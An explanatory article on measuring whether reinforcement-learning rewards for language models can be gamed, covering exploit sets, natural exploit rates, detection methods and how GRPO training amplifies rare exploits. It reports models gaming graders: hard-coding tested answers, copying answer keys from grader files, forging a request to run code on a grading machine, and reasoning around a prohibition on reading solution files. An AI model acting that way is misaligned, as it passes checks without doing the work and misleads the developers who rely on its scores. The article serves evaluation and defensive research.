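# How to tell whether a reinforcement learning reward can be gamed: natural exploit rates and exploits found by deliberate search

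## What a grader rewards, and what it would mean for a reward to be secure

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the kinds of attempt that earned more. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, mainly to improve performance in mathematics, programming and computer use. In those fields, a program can often compute the reward by comparing an answer with a key or running submitted code against tests. When a model earns the reward without doing the intended task, researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming the reward.

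One way to look for exploits is to give the model ordinary tasks and count how often they occur. The other is to search deliberately for wrong work that the grading program will reward. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same reward, and both can be right, because a reward can have exploits that the model rarely or never uses on ordinary tasks.

### One task and three tests

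The literature calls the model being trained the *policy* because it defines a probability distribution over outputs, producing output $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ when given prompt $x$. A *rollout* is one attempt, from prompt to graded result. The *grader*, which many papers call a *verifier*, is whatever turns the output into a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, sorts graders into those that compare a final answer with a reference, those that execute the output, and those that use another language model as a judge.

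In the common training recipe that they describe, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, the policy first produces a group of outputs for the same prompt. The grader gives each output a reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of its group,

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative one less probable, and the loop starts again.

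Suppose the task is to write a function `leap(year)` that returns True for leap years of the Gregorian calendar and False for all others. The grader runs three unit tests, short checks that call the function on a fixed input and compare the result: 2024 should give True, 2023 False and 2000 True. The prompt shows these tests as examples. A program that passes all three earns 1, any other program 0. Here are two programs that earn 1:

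```
def leap(year):   # correct
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

def leap(year):   # wrong
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

The first implements the leap-year rule, including the part about centuries. The second only lists the two years for which the tests expect True, so it gives the wrong answer for all other leap years, such as 1996 and 2028.

In a group of eight rollouts where three pass, including the list, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each passing program, whether the list or a real solution, therefore gets an advantage of about +1.29, and each failing one gets about −0.77. Nothing later in the loop corrects this, because the 0 or 1 is the only information about quality that enters the update. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts.

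### Accepted, correct, and the gap between them

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, separates two functions that are easy to run together. Let $A(y) = 1$ if the grader accepts output $y$, and let $T(y) = 1$ if $y$ is truly correct. A *false accept* is an output with $A(y) = 1$ and $T(y) = 0$, and the exploit set collects all of them:

$$E = \{\, y : A(y) = 1 \text{ and } T(y) = 0 \,\}$$

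(The opposite error, rejecting correct work, can also damage training, but it gives the policy nothing to exploit.)

The software determines $A$, but $T$ depends on what the designer wanted, which someone has to decide first. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer of a mathematics task wants valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false accept. A formal proof can also be a false accept, because the proof checker Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given, and whoever wrote that statement may have mistranslated the problem.

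For the three leap-year tests, $E$ is infinite. Adding a test for 1996 removes the two-year list from it, but a three-year list still passes. Hard-coding the tested answers works against any finite set of tests on a function with unlimited inputs, so adding tests changes which wrong programs pass and how contrived they have to be, but never empties $E$. The kind of error matters as well as the amount. Ray's catalogue of bugs includes a mathematics checker that takes the first number anywhere in a response as the answer, and a code grader that accepts the expected text printed on the screen in place of a returned value. A policy could easily stumble on the first bug while showing its working, but exploiting the second takes a stranger program.

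### Three quantities

The size and kind of $E$ belong to the grader alone. How often a policy lands in $E$ is a second quantity, the *natural exploit rate*, which for one task is the total probability that the policy gives to members of $E$ when nobody has asked it to cheat:

$$p(\pi) = \sum_{y \in E} \pi(y \mid x)$$

The third is the *attack success rate*, the chance that a given searcher, told to obtain the reward without doing the task, finds a member of $E$ within a given number of attempts.

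Some invented numbers show how far apart these can lie. Suppose a policy knows the calendar well. Out of 10,000 rollouts on the leap-year task, on average, 9,000 are correct, 999 fail a test and one is the two-year list. Its natural exploit rate is 0.0001. An evaluator who samples 200 rollouts will see no exploit about 98 times in 100, and will report a rate of 0/200. A colleague then gives the same model the same prompt with one sentence added, asking for a program that passes the tests without implementing the rule. The model writes the list in 20 attempts out of 20. The attack success rate is 1, the observed natural rate is 0, and neither person has made a mistake. (A count of 0 in 200 is compatible with rates far above one in ten thousand, and training can raise a rate that starts that low.)

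Measured exploit rates also depend on which model is playing. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted loopholes in text games and automatically recorded whenever a model used one. In games with a hidden file containing the solution, gpt-5.4 opened the file in 0% of trajectories (runs of one or more games), while grok-4.1-fast opened it in 56.3%. But gpt-5.4 did exploit a different kind of loophole, a bug planted in the game's source code, in 28% of trajectories.

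Attack success likewise depends on the attacker as well as the tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs where each project's own tests grade the repair. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference solution. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same prompt and tests, the average over three runs was 57.8%.

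The chance of finding an exploit also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Attempts are seldom independent, though, and Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) advise against converting between single-attempt and many-attempt figures in *EvalSafetyGap*, their survey of evaluation failures.

An attack result usually does not show how often agents would exploit a reward without being told to. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes an audit that instructed agents to find shortcuts past the grader, without access to its source. They found hacks on 323 tasks, 16% of those tested, and a judging model marked 75% of the passing attempts as hacks. Because these agents were told to cheat, the 75% figure is almost no evidence of how often an agent would cheat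 on these tasks unprompted. The audit was designed to find out whether a task can be hacked at all, and how.

### What "secure" could mean

In the strongest sense, a reward is secure if $E$ is empty. Finite tests cannot achieve this when the inputs are unlimited, as the lists of years show. In a weaker sense, a reward is secure if no policy that training could reach puts enough probability on $E$ to matter. Requiring zero probability would be too strict, because a language model sampled from its full distribution gives every possible output some positive probability. Gupta and Joshi similarly call a systematic false accept exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

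Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal treatment of the problem. They start from two reward functions, the true one and a proxy, and write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy earns under each. The pair is *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

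and otherwise *unhackable*. In words, some move from one policy to another raises one reward and lowers the other. The reversal has to be strict on both sides, so a tie does not count.

The leap-year task shows that whether a grader counts as unhackable can depend heavily on the set of policies. A simplified version has three possible outputs: the correct program, the two-year list, and a program that fails the tests. The grader scores them 1, 1 and 0, and the true scores are 1, 0 and 0. We first consider only the three policies that each always give one of these outputs. The list gets the same score as the correct program from the grader and the same true score as the failing program, so the grader and the true reward never rank a pair in opposite orders. By the definition this grader is unhackable, although the list is in $E$ and earns full reward.

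The same grader becomes hackable once policies can mix the outputs. A policy that writes the correct program 90% of the time and fails otherwise scores 0.9 on both measures. One that writes the correct program 80% of the time and the list 20% of the time gets 1.0 from the grader, but its true score is 0.8. An optimiser that moved from the first policy to the second would raise the reward and make the work worse.

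This is an instance of a general theorem by Skalse and colleagues. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant across policies or both rank every pair of policies alike. The average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so unless one reward is constant or both increase in the same direction, some change in these frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other. A set of policies with any volume has room for a small change of this kind, but a set of three isolated policies does not.

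For a pass/fail grader on a single task, this means that the grader is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if it agrees with the truth on every output. The only exceptions are the useless cases in which a reward is constant, such as a grader that rewards every output. Otherwise, $E$ must be empty, as in the strongest sense, and the grader must never reject a correct output.

Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds if we consider only policies close to the best proxy score, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets have volume. For a finite set of policies, they show that any true reward has some useful proxy that ranks the policies differently and is still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this second theorem, which also requires that the policies' action frequencies not lie on a single line. The corrected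 theorem still shows only that a suitable proxy exists, so it does not help determine whether a particular grader is one.

The theorem is less worrying for people who train models than it first appears. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and add that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Training visits only a tiny part of the space of policies. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reject the condition as too restrictive. They instead take a base policy, require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour, and call the proxy hackable if optimising it gives a lower true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this as the less strict of the two definitions.

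Their version fits practice better, but it leaves a problem with pass/fail graders. If the base is the policy that knows the calendar, the correlation between grader and truth on its outputs is above 0.999, so the grader looks like an excellent proxy. But every mixture of the correct program and the list earns the maximum reward, while its true score can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If training ends on a mixture with more than 10% lists, the policy is worse than the base. The final mixture depends on where training started and what the policy happened to sample.

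So a claim that a reward is secure is incomplete unless it specifies which policies it covers, by stating the model, its starting point and the amount of optimisation. A successful attack proves that $E$ has members and that one searcher could reach them, but not that the policy in training would. A failed attack proves even less, because a better attacker might still succeed.

### Cheats, mistakes and what studies count

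There is another wrong program that passes the three tests:

```
def leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

It is wrong for 1900 and 2100, and people often write it in good faith. It belongs to $E$, as the two-year list does, and would have had the same advantage of +1.29 in the group of eight. Studies differ on whether to count it as reward hacking.

Roth and colleagues count uses of a planted loophole whether or not the model goes on to win the game, so their figure covers attempts that earned nothing. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, begin from passing attempts and call a pass *unearned* if it does not reflect a real solution. Only some unearned passes become *violations*, for which they require evidence of a mechanism for getting round the evaluation, of intent, and of relevance to the grade. One agent in their data wrote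 all seven of the tests it had to write but put them in a new file, where the task's rubric required an existing one. Another asserted that an artwork was number 17 on a web list when the page it had fetched showed no list entries at all. Both passed, and Luo and colleagues count both as unearned without calling either one reward hacking. Rajan leaves intent out altogether: an exploit there is any patch that passes the tests and behaves differently from the reference solution. (Different is not always wrong, which is a complication of its own.)

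Studies also use different denominators. A weaker policy might produce 150 correct programs in 200 rollouts, 40 that fail, and 10 that repeat the divisible-by-four mistake. Ray's exploit rate divides false accepts by all sampled outputs, which gives 5%. The false-positive rate divides them by the wrong outputs only, which gives 20%. The "integrity gap" of Luo and colleagues divides unearned passes by all passes, which gives 6.25%. A study that counted only deliberate cheating would report 0%.

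Which figure to use depends on the question. Evidence of intent matters for judging whether a model behaves honestly, but not for judging whether a grader is secure. The training update reinforces honest mistakes and cheating alike, so a count restricted to proven cheating will understate what training can learn from. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that the different mechanisms of reward hacking should not be pooled into one rate. They ask researchers to state what they counted, how many independent runs they made, whether the model could inspect the tests, and what rule they used to decide that something was an exploit.

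## Counting exploits in ordinary runs, and what a count of zero shows

A natural exploit rate describes one policy, working from one prompt on one set of tasks, so an evaluator has to fix all three before the first rollout. An evaluator checking a reward before training should use the checkpoint that will enter training, with the same sampling settings, and draw the tasks at random from the training set. The prompt should be the training prompt, word for word, with no hint that anyone is looking for cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), for example, gave 13 models multi-step jobs with data and code, using a prompt that listed the model's tools, pointed to the task file and mentioned neither exploits nor oversight.

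The evaluator then runs the rollouts, keeps a full log of each, and does the hardest part, deciding which rollouts contain an exploit.

### Finding the exploits in the logs

One method is to grade each accepted output again with tests the model could not see. On the leap-year task, hidden tests for 1996 and 1900 would catch the two-year list and the divisible-by-four mistake. But hidden tests cannot catch an exploit that produces a correct output. One of Thaman's tasks is to search a 50 MB log for certain request identifiers, which takes an honest solver about eight steps. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the task directory, found the grader's file of precomputed identifiers, and copied them out in two steps. The copied identifiers were correct, so the run passed. Thaman's rules flagged it only because the run's log showed o3 opening the file.

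Someone has to read the logs to catch such cases, and with thousands of rollouts the reader is usually another language model. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a language model judge with held-out tests on programming problems and checked both against human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests improved detection only minimally.

Ambiguous cases are much harder to judge. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had agents repair faults in running applications, then had four language models score each run for suspicious behaviour from 0 to 1, counting 0.85 or more as an exploit. On the same 2,272 runs, the exploit share was 0.0% with Claude Opus 5 or Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, 1.0% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.2% with GPT-6 Astra. The share with any flag ranged from 15.0% with Opus 5 to 68.3% with Astra. Opus 5.5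 and Astra ranked the runs in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.85), so they differed mainly in how strictly they scored them. Fu and colleagues do not claim that any of the four judges is more accurate than the others. But an evaluator using only one of the Claude models would have reported no exploits, while one using only Astra would have reported about 70.

Planting traps in the tasks lets researchers count exploits without relying on judgement. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) adds a folder named `admin`, containing the reference solution and the tests, to each of 89 command-line tasks. Monitoring software logs every access to these files, so each flag is a real access. The software detects nothing else, and an agent that finds some other way past the tests counts as honest, so Roth and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds.

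Unusually high scores sometimes reveal an exploit. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, describes systems that reached impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup. This sign is useful only when an exploit can score higher than honest work could, which rules out pass/fail tasks, where both score 1.

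Whatever the method, the evaluator should count attempts and rewarded exploits separately. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 on the web-search benchmark BrowseComp. Anthropic documented sixteen failed attempts to recover the answer key and two successful ones. Only the two successes could have earned a reward for training to reinforce. The failures are still worth reporting, since a small change in the environment might turn them into successes. The survey also cites METR's finding that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its runs on an early version of the benchmark MirrorCode. That is a rate of attempts and should not be read as a rate of rewarded exploits. Thaman's exploit rates mix the two, because they include attempts to crash the grader, which earn nothing under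 the benchmark's rules.

### What zero out of 300 leaves open

Suppose the count comes out at zero. Let $p$ be the natural exploit rate, averaged over tasks, and suppose for now that the $n$ rollouts are independent and that the detector misses nothing. Each rollout is free of exploits with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ are free of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

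$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 300 rollouts the bound is 1.0%, meaning that a policy with a higher exploit rate would produce at least one exploit in more than 95% of evaluations of this size. This does not imply that the rate is near 1.0%, or that it has a 95% chance of being lower.

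The policy that knows the calendar writes the two-year list once in 10,000 rollouts. The evaluator's 0 out of 200 gives an upper bound of 1.5%, which is 150 times the true rate. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 rollouts without an exploit. At $5 to $50 each, the price of Thaman's runs, those rollouts would cost $150,000 to $1.5 million.

If the detector catches only 60% of exploits, the evaluator sees them at a rate of $0.6p$, where $p$ is the true rate. Zero detections in 300 rollouts then give an upper bound of 1.0% on $0.6p$, and dividing by 0.6 raises the bound on $p$ to 1.7%. The evaluator has to measure the detector's catch rate by running it on logs that contain known exploits, and the result holds only for exploits like those.

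The 300 rollouts may also amount to fewer than 300 independent observations. Suppose the evaluator drew 30 tasks at random from a large training set and ran ten rollouts on each. Some tasks have an easy loophole and others do not, so ten clean tries on one task are weak evidence about another. The evaluator has only 30 observations of whether this policy produces an exploit within ten tries at a task, and the upper bound on the share of tasks where it would is $1 - 0.05^{1/30}$, or 9.5%. In a training set of 10,000 tasks, that allows up to 950 such tasks. If the policy exploits them on every try, the average rate per rollout could also be 9.5%. One rollout on each of 300 random tasks takes about as much compute and keeps the 1.0% bound on the average rate.

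Thaman found no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5 on the standard tasks, and gives an upper limit of 1.3% on the exploit rate for each model. (Thaman's intervals are two-sided, with 2.5% at each end, so the limit for a zero count is about $3.7/n$.) The 1.3% fits the design's 240 single steps and 35 chains of steps if they are counted as 275 independent observations. But the single steps are repeated versions of only 24 kinds, six in each of four task families, so the limit is sound for more steps of those kinds and much weaker for other kinds of work.

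Thaman's detector applied fixed rules to the logs. To check it, Thaman read 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no missed exploits. By the same formula, this count of zero means that up to 5.8% of unflagged runs could still contain an exploit. The uncertainty about the detector is several times larger than the 1.3% from sampling.

Thaman also made the tasks harder by adding data and hidden checks and tightening limits, but left the loopholes unchanged. The exploit rate rose to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.2% for Opus 4.5. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, but the rate rose for all 13 models. Thaman attributes this to exploits becoming attractive when the honest solution takes much more work than the shortcut. Honest successes took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard tasks, compared with 12 on the standard ones. An exploit rate measured on easy tasks is therefore likely to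 be too low for training on hard ones.

### The same loopholes, other models and other prompts

Across Thaman's 13 models, the exploit rate on the standard tasks ranged from 0% for the two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 second highest at 11.8%. All the models worked on the same task families, with the same graders and loopholes. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of 0.6%. The two share an architecture and their initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Thaman points out that the two differ in their whole later training, so the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. But the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% intervals are 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero.

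Some of the exact rates are hard to reconcile with the sample size. For example, Thaman reports a rate of 0.4% for V3 on one task family, but the design provides fewer than 100 observations per family, so even one exploit would give a rate above 1%. The broad ordering of the models is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

The natural exploit rate also depends on the environment. When Thaman restricted the models' access to files, protected the scoring scripts and verified each step, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed. A low rate could therefore be due to either the policy or the grader.

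Newer models differ even more. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test for reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, gives these rates over 25 scenarios: 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer who tried these scenarios only with GPT-6.2 Astra might conclude that their scoring was nearly sound, even though Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited it more than half the time.

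Since 0.8% is less than one in 25 (4%), Gray Swan must have run the scenarios more than once or given partial scores. But repeated runs do not add scenarios. By the same calculation as for the 30 tasks, a model that exploited none of the 25 could still exploit up to 11.3% of similar scenarios.

The prompt can affect how often exploits occur as much as the choice of model does. Roth and colleagues ran five models on their 89 tasks with the `admin` folder in place, once with the original prompt and once with each of four added warnings. The mildest was that the environment might include a vulnerability, with a request to avoid it. The second mentioned a possible information leak. The third prohibited accessing files with solutions or tests, and the fourth prohibited reading the contents of `admin`. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the model accessed the planted files.

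| Model | No warning | Possible vulnerability | Possible leak | No solution or test files | No reading of `admin` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

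GPT-5.6 Sol accessed the files in 30 of 87 runs without a warning and in 0 of 89 runs when the prompt prohibited solution and test files. The answers were in the same folder both times, so an evaluator who had used only the second prompt would have reported zero exploits, with an upper bound of 3.3% on the exploit rate, for an environment where the model could open the answer key.

The exception is Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose rate rose under the mildest warning from 41 of 86 runs to 52 of 87. With one run per task, a rise of that size could be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that the warning did not help. Models did not always follow more explicit instructions either. In one run under the strictest prompt, GLM-5.2 ran the solution script, then reasoned that the rule forbade reading the files but perhaps not running them.

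Roth and colleagues argue that the mildest warning is the most relevant to developers who want to keep a model from cheating, because developers can always ask for honesty but cannot name a loophole they do not know about. The column that matches the training prompt is the one to use for checking a reward before training. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a smaller test with four scenarios, also found that results were highly sensitive to changes in the prompt.

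Opening the folder may not always be cheating. Its README explains what the files are for and does not forbid opening them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, mentioned this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. But NIST, the US standards institute, argues that an evaluation's validity depends on whether a run violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. The monitoring software does not check whether a run that opened the folder then passed, so the rates in the table are closer to rates of attempts than of rewarded exploits.

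Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models, all except Gemini, on two other reward hacking benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description and a model can pass only by cheating, all four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, none cheated on more than 2%. GLM-5.2 accessed the planted files most often of the four but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. So the exploit rate on one set of tasks is a poor predictor of the rate on another, and the ranking of the models may also change.

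### Rates too small to sample

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate the probability of a rare event. It samples from a different distribution, where the event is common, and gives each occurrence less weight to correct for the higher frequency.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried this on exploits in programming tasks. It fine-tuned a copy of the model on examples of exploits that contained no reasoning. When this copy, which EleutherAI calls the donor, then reasoned about a task, its reasoning still resembled the original model's but led to an exploit more often. EleutherAI took the first few words of the donor's reasoning, placed them at the start of the original model's reasoning, and let the original model continue from there. For one task $x$ and $m$ attempts, the estimated exploit rate is

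$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[y_i \in E]\;\frac{\pi(z_i \mid x)}{q(z_i \mid x)}$$

where $z_i$ is the borrowed opening in attempt $i$ and $y_i$ is the finished output. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y_i \in E]$ is 1 if the output is an exploit and 0 otherwise. The fraction divides the probability that the original model would have written the opening by the probability that the donor would. EleutherAI then averages the estimate over tasks.

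Suppose the policy that has the calendar information starts its reasoning with "only the tested years matter" once in 40,000 rollouts, and after that opening writes the two-year list 80% of the time. This route contributes 0.00002 to its exploit rate. The donor uses the same opening half the time, so about ten of 20 attempts will start with it, and about eight will end in the list. Each of the eight has a weight of 1/40,000 divided by 1/2, or 0.00005, and the estimate is 8 × 0.00005 / 20 = 0.00002. Twenty attempts are therefore enough to estimate the rate of an event that ordinary sampling would produce about once in 50,000 rollouts.

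But the true rate of this policy is 0.0001. The other 0.00008 could come from rollouts that begin with no sign of the exploit, perhaps by going over the examples in the prompt, and then start listing them. If the donor never writes such an opening, the estimate stays at a fifth of the true rate however many samples the evaluator takes. The method is right on average if the donor gives some probability to every opening that the policy might use, but an opening that the donor writes once in a billion samples will almost never appear in practice.

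EleutherAI ran into this problem when it applied the method to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, at several stages of fine-tuning on exploits. It compared the estimates with rates from ordinary sampling, which were higher than natural rates because the prompts contained hints about the loopholes. At the first stage, ordinary sampling gave a rate of about 3 in 10,000, while the estimate was 3 in a billion. The estimates for the early stages were two to five orders of magnitude too low. Later estimates were within a factor of about four of the sampled rates, although three of them exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability.

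The logs show why the early failures occurred. At one early stage, 62.5% of the exploits followed reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The model's reasoning was innocent but its code exploited the grader, whereas the donor's openings were about exploiting it from the start. The trend of the estimates was more useful than their level, because it separated the types of exploit that later became common from the others. EleutherAI considers this an easy test, however, because most of the negative cases came from models that it had not trained on exploits.

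Importance sampling has worked better for harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then corrected their estimates for the change. They also mixed the altered model with the original so that any output the original could produce could still be sampled. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The models answered single questions without a separate reasoning stage, and an agent's long run is a harder case.

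Their results also show that taking only a few samples can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. Small changes in wording mattered here too. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst of 25 paraphrases. If exploit rates are similarly sensitive to wording, an estimate for one wording of a task could be far off for another.

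Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, offers a way to extrapolate from a small set of tasks to a large one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used it to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a large collection is to produce an unwanted behaviour. They first find the probability $p$ of the behaviour for each prompt in a small sample and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above $\psi$ is approximately a straight line, $a\psi + b$. Setting that share to $1/n$ gives the score to expect from the worst of $n$ prompts:

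$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line.

In an invented example, an evaluator estimates the exploit probability on each of 1,000 tasks and finds that one task in 100 has a probability of at least 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. From the first probability to the second, $-\log p$ falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. On the straight line, it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of tasks, to 5.2 for 10,000 tasks and 3.9 for 100,000. The forecast for the highest exploit probability is therefore about 0.006 among 10,000 tasks and about 0.02 among 100,000.

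Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, using at most 1,000 prompts to predict the worst probability among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual worst probability in 72% of cases, and too low in 34%. This is accurate enough to decide whether a problem deserves attention, but not to rule it out. The forecast also assumes that the new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones and that the model stays the same, but training changes the model.

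The method also needs a probability above zero for the worst tasks, so an evaluator who has seen no exploits in ten rollouts on each task has no scores to fit. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided sampling by computing the probability of one fixed harmful text. This works poorly for exploits, because a model can write the same cheat in many ways. Angell and colleagues instead used their importance-sampling estimates, but for exploits those depend on a donor that can find the right openings.

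All these methods miss exploits that nobody has thought of. EleutherAI needed examples of exploits to train its donor, and Jones and colleagues had to define the behaviour before they could forecast it. In an early version of the Incident-Arena tasks, Claude Opus 5 packed a program into a request, forged a cookie and sent the request to the grading machine, which unpacked and ran the program. Traps on the solution files would not have detected this. A donor that had learned to hard-code test answers would probably not have produced this exploit, and a forecast of how often models open answer keys would not have covered it.

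## What training can do with an exploit that was rare or unseen

Training uses far more rollouts than an evaluation does, so it can produce exploits that the evaluator was very unlikely to see. An exploit that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts on average has a 97% chance of being absent from a sample of 300. A training run of a million rollouts should contain about 100 instances, even if training never makes the exploit more common. An exploit a hundred times rarer still has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in that run.

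If the exploit rate stays at 1 in 10,000, those 100 rollouts are a negligible part of training. But each of them earned the reward, and training makes rewarded outputs more probable, so the rate could also climb until the policy uses the exploit almost every time. Experiments have produced both outcomes. Which one occurs seems to depend mainly on how often the policy can earn the reward by doing the task as intended, and on whether the same exploit works on many tasks.

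### The effect of one rewarded rollout

Suppose a task is so hard that seven rollouts in a GRPO group of eight fail, and the eighth earns the reward with an exploit. The mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8, so the exploit's advantage is

$$\frac{1 - 1/8}{\sqrt{7}/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

and each failure gets about −0.38. More generally, if $k$ of $G$ rollouts earn the reward, each of them gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$. On an easier task, where four other rollouts in the group are correct, the exploit would be one of five rewarded outputs and get only 0.77. An exploit therefore gets its strongest push on tasks where almost nothing else earns the reward.

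Gupta and Joshi note that Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, does not divide by the standard deviation. The lone exploit then gets an advantage of 0.875, and the exploit among five rewarded outputs gets 0.375, so the exploit is still reinforced more strongly on the hard task, but by a smaller margin.

If all eight rollouts earn the reward, every advantage is zero, just as when all eight fail. So once a policy exploits a task on every attempt, the reward no longer reinforces the exploit, but doesn't discourage it either.

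### What an exploit can displace

To see where these pushes lead, we can ask which policy training would reach if it ran to its optimum. A common way to write the goal is to maximise the expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] \; - \; \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the new policy's outputs, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, $R(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must have the same value for every output. Otherwise, moving some probability from an output with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the total. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

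$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, \exp(R(y)/\beta)$$

With a reward of 0 or 1, this multiplies the probability of every accepted output by $e^{1/\beta}$, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Exploits become more likely relative to failures but not to correct solutions, because exploits and correct solutions receive the same reward.

Let $p_E$ be the probability that the starting policy exploits the task and $p_C$ the probability that it solves it correctly. After training, the exploit rate is

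$$\pi^*(E) = \frac{e^{1/\beta}\, p_E}{e^{1/\beta}(p_E + p_C) + (1 - p_E - p_C)} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_C} \quad \text{as } \beta \to 0$$

So as the penalty weakens, the exploit rate approaches the share of exploits among the outputs that the grader accepted at the start.

If $p_E = 0.0001$ and $p_C = 0.5$, the limit is 0.0001/0.5001, or about 0.02%. Training can at most double the exploit rate on this task, because the policy already earns the reward half the time. If the task is much harder, with $p_C = 0.000001$, and $p_E$ stays the same, the limit is 0.0001/0.000101, or about 99%.

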